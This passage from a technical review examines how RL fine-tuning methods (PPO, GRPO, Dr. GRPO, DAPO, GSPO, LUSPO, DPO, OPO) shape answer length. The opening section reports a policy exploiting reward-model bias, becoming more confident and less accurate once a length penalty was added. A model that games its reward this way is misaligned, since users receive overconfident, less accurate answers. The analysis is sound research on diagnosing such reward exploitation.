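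| Accuracy on short factual questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |

With the largest penalty, the policy became more confident and less accurate on factual questions. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They argue that removing the incentive for length redirects optimisation towards other features that the reward model favours. Expressions of doubt make answers longer, and reward models often score confident answers higher, so dropping those expressions reduces the penalty and often raises the score.

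The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 19 percentage points, 15 from a drop in accuracy and only 4 from a rise in confidence. The team did not test whether the reward model's preference for confidence caused either change. The penalty may also have been too strong. Answers averaged 192 tokens before training and grew only to 204 without a penalty, but the larger penalty pushed them well below their original length.

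A simple model in the paper shows how such a shift can happen. Suppose the reward is the sum of length, confidence and quality, each measured in standard deviations, and the features follow a joint normal distribution in the original policy's answers. With a KL penalty of strength β, removing length from the reward changes the average of another feature by

−ρ/β

where ρ is that feature's correlation with length in the original policy's answers. If β = 1 and confident answers tend to be short, with ρ = −0.3, average confidence rises by 0.3 standard deviations. If quality has a correlation of +0.3 with length, average quality falls by 0.3. The reward's weight on confidence stays the same throughout. Confidence rises because the policy no longer has an incentive to write long answers, which tended to be less confident.

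Lamparth and colleagues use this model to prove that tests on a fixed set of answers cannot distinguish a successful repair from a harmful one, even if the true quality of every answer is known. This is because the outcome depends on correlations in the policy's own answers, which may differ from those in the fixed set. They recommend using the repaired reward model to train a policy, or to select among a policy's answers, and then measuring quality, confidence and agreement with the user as well as length. None of the 30 published repairs they reviewed came with all the measurements needed to show that it had worked without shifting the bias elsewhere.

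## Length effects in methods without a critic

Training without a critic removes the critic's errors, but answer length can still change. A reward that favours long answers has the same effect in GRPO as in PPO. GRPO's formula also divides by answer length and by the spread of rewards, and these divisions can introduce further length effects.

### What disappears with the critic

GRPO and RLOO use an answer's complete reward, much as PPO does at λ = 1. Shen, Luo and colleagues explain in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) that this avoids the bias of a critic's later predictions but adds noise.

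Several of the length effects described earlier require a critic, so they cannot occur in methods without one. A critic copied from a reward model can underrate unfinished text, which encourages the policy to stop early. A critic whose predictions stay too close to the average can prolong responses that are likely to fail. A critic can also continue to predict a biased reward after a team has repaired it. SPPO, whose critic takes only the prompt as input, avoids some of these problems too.

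Response length can still change for legitimate reasons. A discount, a length cap or a real link between length and correctness affects the reward in the same way with or without a critic.

### Small length bonuses and the standard deviation

A reward model's bias toward long answers also remains, and GRPO can increase its effect. Suppose a policy generates four equally good answers to a prompt, and the reward model scores each at 0.8 plus 0.0001 per token.

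| Answer length | Score | Score minus group mean | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.81 | −0.015 | −1.34 |
| 200 tokens | 0.82 | −0.005 | −0.45 |
| 300 tokens | 0.83 | +0.005 | +0.45 |
| 400 tokens | 0.84 | +0.015 | +1.34 |

The scores differ by at most 0.03, but dividing by the group's standard deviation of 0.011 gives these equally good answers the same advantages as four answers of very different quality, scored 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Without the division, the second group's advantages would be 20 times as large as the first's.

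Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's scores gives more weight to prompts whose answers are about equally good, and length accounts for most of the difference in scores on those prompts. Within a group, the division rescales the effects of length and quality equally, so their relative importance stays the same.

A verifier that ignores length would give all four answers the same reward if they were correct, so the update would be zero. Such ties are common. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) sampled eight answers to each problem in two popular reasoning datasets. All eight got the same reward on 53% of the problems in one and 73% in the other. Reward models give continuous scores, which seldom tie, so even a tiny length preference can produce an update where a verifier would produce none.

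With a verifier, dividing by the standard deviation affects length only indirectly. If one of eight answers is correct, its advantage is 2.65, compared with 1 for each correct answer if half are correct. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* points out that the division gives extra weight to questions that the policy almost always or almost never solves. If those questions need unusually long or short answers, the extra weight may change the average length.

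### How a shared advantage reaches individual tokens

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it might seem unable to single out words that lead to longer answers. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, explain how it can. Let m_i measure how strongly a feature, such as a particular word, appears in answer i. Because the group's advantages sum to zero, the net push on that feature is approximately

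Σ A_i m_i = Σ A_i (m_i − average m)

The update has no net effect on the probability of a word that is equally common in every answer. If the four answers in the table contain "Additionally" zero, one, two and three times, the advantages summed over every occurrence come to about +4.5, and the update makes the word more likely. An accurate critic would credit the word by predicting a longer answer after it appears. GRPO gets a similar result by comparing whole answers.

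Cheng and colleagues measured how each token's probability changed in a GRPO update with a verifier. Nearly half the tokens moved in the opposite direction to their answer's advantage. In both correct and incorrect answers, tokens that became more likely had higher Monte Carlo values than those that became less likely. This supports the idea that GRPO can assign token-level credit without a critic, but the measurements concern correctness, not a length bonus.

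### Length exploitation in DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has neither a critic nor a separate reward model, and it does not sample new answers during training. It trains the policy directly on pairs of existing answers, y_w and y_l, of which people preferred y_w. For each pair with prompt x, it minimises

−log σ(β log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)])

Here σ is the logistic function, and β controls how close the policy π stays to the reference model π_ref. The quantity β log(π/π_ref) is an implicit reward.

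In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Park, Ermon and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two preference datasets. Preferred answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones, at 79.6 and 75.7 tokens in a dialogue dataset and 37.9 and 35.2 in a summary dataset. Yet after DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long on average as those in the data. Singhal and colleagues similarly found that a mild length imbalance in the preferences became a strong bias in the reward models they studied.

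Lower values of β produced longer answers. The theory behind DPO predicts this, because the policy that best balances a reward r against the KL penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) exp(r/β)

If r includes an unjustified bonus of 0.001 per token, 100 extra tokens multiply an answer's relative probability by 1.2 at β = 0.5 and by 7.4 at β = 0.05. The formula does not limit this preference to the lengths found in the data. Park and colleagues likewise link the growth in length to extrapolation beyond the training examples.

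One remedy subtracts a length penalty from the reward in the derivation of DPO, which adds α(|y_w| − |y_l|) inside the sigmoid σ in the loss, where |y| is an answer's length in tokens. At the start of training, standard DPO gives every pair a gradient weight of 0.5. With α = 0.01, the weight falls to 0.27 if the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer and rises to 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter. The policy therefore learns less from pairs in which length could explain the preference.

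The penalty kept answer lengths much closer to those of the original model. At the same β, it made no statistically significant difference to how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to those in the data. A low β with the penalty gave answers about as long as a high β without it, but its win rate was close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries. This means that length was only part of what DPO had learned from the preferences.

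### Dividing by answer length

GRPO also averages the loss over the tokens of each answer before it averages over answers. Without clipping and the KL term, its objective for a group of K answers is

(1/K) Σ_i (1/T_i) Σ_t ρ_{i,t} A_i

where T_i is the length of answer i and ρ_{i,t} is the ratio of new to old token probability. If a 100-token wrong answer and a 1,000-token wrong answer both have an advantage of −1, each token gets a penalty of 0.01 in the first and 0.001 in the second. The short answer's tokens get ten times the penalty. Correct answers have the opposite pattern, with more encouragement per token for short ones. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* concludes that GRPO favours short correct answers and long wrong ones.

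The effect on average length is less obvious. For the first update from a batch, with the advantages held fixed, the expected direction is the gradient of

E[A/T]

so the policy learns to increase its advantage per token. Suppose half of its answers are correct at every length. The average advantage is then zero at every length, and dividing by T leaves it at zero. The division creates no overall push towards longer or shorter answers in this case.

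Dividing each response's loss by its length affects response length when the text already indicates whether the answer will succeed. In this example, a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.5 and a correct one +0.5, before any division by the standard deviation. If a prefix is certain to fail, the penalty is 0.005 for ending at 100 tokens and 0.0005 for ending at 1,000, so the update favours continuing. If it is certain to succeed, the reward is larger for ending at 100 tokens, so the update favours stopping. A critic whose predictions stay too close to the average can produce the same pattern when λ is below 1. Replacing such a critic with GRPO may therefore not remove the pattern, because GRPO's division by length can also produce it.

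The two pushes start out equal in size but may not stay equal. A correct answer can shrink only so far before it lacks room for the necessary reasoning, while a wrong answer can grow up to the length cap.

Length normalisation also lets the level of the baseline affect answer length. In the same example, a baseline of 0.3 gives an average advantage of +0.2 at every length. Dividing by T gives 0.002 for a 100-token answer and 0.0002 for a 1,000-token answer, which favours short answers. A baseline of 0.7 would favour long ones. GRPO avoids this because its advantages average zero in every group, but PPO's critic can be consistently too high or too low. With length normalisation, such an error can change answer length even at λ = 1, where it would otherwise cancel on average.

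### Dr. GRPO and the PPO code

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, published in March 2025, proposed a corrected method called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"). It computes the advantage as the reward minus the group mean, without dividing by the standard deviation. It also divides every answer's loss by the same constant, such as the length cap, instead of by that answer's length.

The paper compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on competition mathematics with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Answers grew longer under both methods as the reward rose. After the reward levelled off, GRPO's answers kept growing, while Dr. GRPO's grew much less. On test problems, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter than GRPO's, with no loss of overall accuracy. GRPO also increased length more in a similar comparison on a Llama model with extra mathematics training.

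The early growth under Dr. GRPO suggests that longer reasoning earned more reward and that normalisation explains only part of the increase. The experiment removed both divisions at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed. As a policy improves, its wrong answers also come increasingly from harder problems, so they might get longer on average even if the policy's length on each problem stayed the same.

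PPO's published objective sums over tokens without dividing by answer length, but all five popular open-source PPO codebases that the paper examined did divide by it. Some of this code was older than GRPO, so the length bias cannot have come from dropping the critic. The paper suggests that developers carried the practice over from pretraining, where they pack text into blocks of a fixed length, so averaging over a block divides by a constant.

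Open-Reasoner-Zero was one of the five codebases, so length normalisation may have made its answers grow, in addition to the reward. Its critic could also have contributed, since a baseline that is too high favours longer answers when the loss divides by length.

### Other ways to average the loss

Later methods differ in what they divide by. The table shows how much weight each method gives to a token in a 100-token answer relative to one in a 1,000-token answer to the same prompt, if the advantages are equal and no clipping occurs.

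| Method | Divides the summed token loss by | Relative weight per token |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The answer's length | 10 to 1 |
| Dr. GRPO | A constant | 1 to 1 |
| DAPO | The total number of tokens in the group | 1 to 1 |
| GSPO | The answer's length, in effect | 10 to 1 |
| LUSPO | Nothing | 1 to 1 |

DAPO's divisor still depends slightly on each answer's length. In a group of 16 answers averaging 1,000 tokens, lengthening one answer from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens raises the divisor from 16,000 to 17,000. This reduces the weight of each token in that answer by about 6%, compared with 50% under GRPO.

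*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) compared the GRPO and DAPO ways of averaging. With GRPO, Qwen3-1.7B-Base's wrong answers became much longer than its correct ones, and training was unstable. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already been trained on long reasoning, trained stably with GRPO. The difference may come from how much answer lengths varied, because GRPO's token weights become more unequal as lengths vary more. Early in training with DAPO's averaging, the standard deviation of length among answers to the same prompt was 110% of the mean for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 45% for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B.

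Weighting all tokens equally, as DAPO's averaging does, did not keep answers short. Without a length penalty, Qwen3-4B-Base wrote more than 12,000 tokens per answer on AIME 2024 and got 19.5% right. With the best setting of a length penalty that was stronger on easy problems, it wrote about 6,600 tokens and got 24.7% right. On AIME 2025, though, accuracy rose with length throughout the range tested, from 13.3% to 21.5%. Removing a bias from the loss does not by itself bring the policy to its most accurate length.

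Nohara and colleagues also tried training on only the eight shortest of every 16 answers. Other researchers had reported that this shortened answers, but here it made them longer than the DAPO baseline's. Nohara and colleagues suggest that the filter removed long wrong answers from training, so the policy no longer learned to avoid them. This fits the theory that weak penalties on long wrong answers allow length to grow.

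The number of updates per batch also affected response length. When Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained using DAPO's averaging with 16 successive updates per batch of 512 prompts, its answers became shorter and its accuracy fell. With one update per batch of 64 prompts, its answers became longer and training remained stable. Length comparisons between papers can therefore be misleading even when the papers use the same loss.

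### GSPO and LUSPO

Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) replaces the separate probability ratio for each token with one ratio for the whole answer:

s_i = (π(y_i | x)/π_old(y_i | x))^(1/T_i)

GSPO's importance ratio is the geometric mean of an answer's token ratios. Its gradient includes a factor of 1/T_i, where T_i is the number of tokens in the answer, so GSPO weights tokens by length much as GRPO does. GSPO also clips entire answers, which removes far more tokens from an update than GRPO's token-level clipping.

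Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that the clipping turns a mostly balanced length bias into a push towards short answers. In their set-up, a wrong answer stops contributing once its ratio falls by 0.2%, and a correct one once its ratio rises by 0.25%, so the clipping removes more wrong answers than correct ones from the update. The remaining advantages are positive on average, and dividing them by length favours short answers, as a baseline that is too low also does.

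The LUSPO method multiplies each answer's term in the loss by the answer's length, which cancels the factor of 1/T_i. The next table gives the average answer length on validation problems and the average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks, four for the first model and two for the second.

| Model | GSPO length | LUSPO length | GSPO accuracy | LUSPO accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 tokens | 3,940 tokens | 37.3% | 41.3% |
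| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 tokens | 11,014 tokens | 68.0% | 80.0% |

LUSPO, which removes the effect of dividing by answer length in GSPO, produced answers 51% and 63% longer than GSPO's. Dr. GRPO removed the same factor from GRPO and limited the growth of answers, so the factor can push length in either direction. It mainly reduces the penalty on long wrong answers in GRPO, but mainly favours short correct answers in GSPO, where correct answers dominate the update.

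Answer length depended on the training problems as well as the loss. On one dataset of science and diagram questions, GSPO steadily shortened a vision-language model's answers, while GRPO lengthened them under otherwise identical settings. When Liu and colleagues added harder mathematics problems, answers also grew longer under GSPO.

The LUSPO paper interprets the method's faster growth in response length as a sign of greater ability. The higher accuracy supports this for the models tested, but Nohara and colleagues show that length and accuracy can also move in opposite directions.

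### Training on correct or wrong answers alone

If length normalisation lengthens wrong answers and shortens correct ones, the effect should be easier to see when a model trains on only correct or only wrong answers. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B on number puzzles with GRPO and with two simpler methods. The first raised the probability of the model's own correct answers, and the second also lowered the probability of wrong answers.

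Length stayed roughly constant when training used only correct answers. When training used both correct and wrong answers, as with GRPO, wrong answers first became shorter and then much longer, while correct ones lengthened only slightly. The number of wrong answers fell under all the methods, so a shift towards harder puzzles is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Samineni and colleagues attribute the length effect to the combination of giving every token the same advantage and scaling by length. The scaling is the more plausible cause, because a shared advantage alone gives an unbiased update if the baseline is independent of the answer. But their comparison changed which answers the model learned from, so it does not isolate the effect of scaling.

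Mu and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on only wrong or only correct answers, first with GRPO and then with the Dr. GRPO correction for length bias. They tested each model with limits of about 32,000 and 8,000 tokens per answer. A larger loss of accuracy under the shorter limit suggests that the model relies more on long answers.

| Training | AIME 2024 accuracy | Loss under the shorter limit | AMC 2023 accuracy | Loss under the shorter limit |
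|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, wrong answers only | 34.95% | 5.26 points | 68.77% | 4.76 points |
| GRPO, correct answers only | 34.01% | 3.75 points | 69.48% | 2.41 points |
| Corrected, wrong answers only | 33.18% | 4.90 points | 68.34% | 4.24 points |
| Corrected, correct answers only | 33.65% | 3.70 points | 68.73% | 2.56 points |

The correction did not change the conclusion that a short length limit hurts models trained on wrong answers more. The difference between the two kinds of training shrank from 1.5 to 1.2 points on AIME and from 2.4 to 1.7 on AMC. Length normalisation might account for this small reduction, but most of the difference has another cause.

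That cause is not obvious from the theory. Without length normalisation, raising the probability of correct answers follows the gradient of the chance of success, and lowering the probability of wrong answers follows minus the gradient of the chance of failure. The two chances sum to 1, so for any one prompt both kinds of training push the model in the same expected direction. However, if the success rate is p, a correct answer has an advantage of 1 − p and a wrong one −p, so training on correct answers emphasises hard prompts and training on wrong answers emphasises easy ones. Repeated updates from the same batch could also make their results differ.

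### Baselines that use length deliberately

Some methods without a critic put length into the baseline on purpose, to reduce noise. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline*, start from the constant baseline that minimises the variance of the update for a prompt:

b* = E[‖g‖² R]/E[‖g‖²]

where g is the gradient of the log-probability of the whole answer. Answers with large gradients add the most noise, so the best baseline lies closer to their rewards. Computing each answer's gradient separately would be expensive. Hao and colleagues assume that the gradients of different tokens are nearly perpendicular and similar in size, which makes ‖g‖² proportional to length. The baseline then becomes a length-weighted mean reward:

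b* = E[T R]/E[T]

Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct and take 100 tokens, and the other half are wrong and take 1,000. The mean reward is 0.5, but the length-weighted mean, b*, is 100/1,100, or about 0.09. Using b* as the baseline changes the advantage of a correct answer from +0.5 to +0.91 and that of a wrong answer from −0.5 to −0.09. The expected update stays the same, because b* depends only on the prompt and the policy, not on the length of the particular answer being judged.

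In practice, the method, called OPO, estimates b* from a group that includes the answer itself. Let w_i be answer i's share of all the tokens in the group, and let b_{−i} be the length-weighted mean reward of the others. Then

A_i = (1 − w_i)(R_i − b_{−i})

The factor 1 − w_i is smaller for longer answers. In a group of eight whose other answers average 1,000 tokens, it is 0.99 for a 100-token answer, 0.88 for a 1,000-token answer and 0.64 for a 4,000-token answer. GRPO's length normalisation has a similar but stronger effect, and would give each token in the 100-token answer 40 times the weight of each token in the 4,000-token answer. Using b_{−i} as the baseline would remove the bias, as RLOO's leave-one-out baseline does for the ordinary mean.

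OPO performed about as well as GRPO when both used each batch for a single update. It scored 68.5% on AIME 2024 and 50.0% on AIME 2025, compared with GRPO's 68.0% and 50.2%. OPO also omitted GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so these scores do not isolate the effect of weighting the baseline by length. Combining OPO's baseline with length normalisation would be unwise. In the example, a baseline of 0.09 makes the average advantage positive, so dividing the loss by length would favour short answers.

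Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, let the baseline change from token to token. At position t, they weight each answer's reward by the squared gradients that its tokens have accumulated so far. They approximate each token's contribution by

1 − 2π(y_t | s_t) + Σ_y π(y | s_t)²

A token that the policy was certain to choose adds nothing to an answer's weight, while a choice between two equally likely tokens adds 0.5. A long answer that is mostly predictable can therefore have less weight than a short one with many uncertain choices.

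This baseline depends on elapsed position because it includes only answers still in progress at position t. In the earlier example of 100 answers to one problem, equal weights would give a baseline of 0.7 at the start and 0.33 at 5,000 tokens. A critic whose only input was elapsed position would learn the same values. The exact baseline introduces no bias because it does not depend on which token the policy chooses next.

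Li and colleagues report that groups of four answers matched the performance of standard methods with groups of 32, while using over 65% fewer tokens. They describe the bias from estimating the baseline within a group of N answers as negligible and proportional to 1/N. The bias may not be negligible at the end of the longest answer. Once every other answer has finished, the baseline equals that answer's own reward, so its advantage is zero. If the longest answer is wrong, it would get no penalty for the tokens after the others end. The method could use the group's ordinary leave-one-out mean at those positions. Only leaving each answer out of its own baseline would not solve the problem, because no other answers remain there.

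### Length channels by method

The table compares the ways length can enter training. The PPO column describes the standard method with a critic, and the Dr. GRPO column describes the method as published, without a KL term.

| Source of the length effect | PPO | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for long answers in the reward or data | Yes, through the reward model | Yes, and larger when scores are close | Yes, through the reward model | Yes, through the preference pairs |
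| Real link between length and correctness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the preferences reflect it |
| Length cap during sampling | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, because it samples no answers |
| KL term | Usually a cost per token in the reward | In the loss | None | Built into the loss through β |
| Critic errors at later prefixes | Yes, if λ is below 1 | No | No | No |
| Baseline consistently too high or too low | Only if the code divides by answer length | No, because the group mean centres the advantages | No | No baseline |
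| Division by each answer's length | Not in the formula, but in all five codebases examined in 2025 | Yes | No | No |
| Division by the standard deviation of rewards | Often across the batch | Within each group | No | No |
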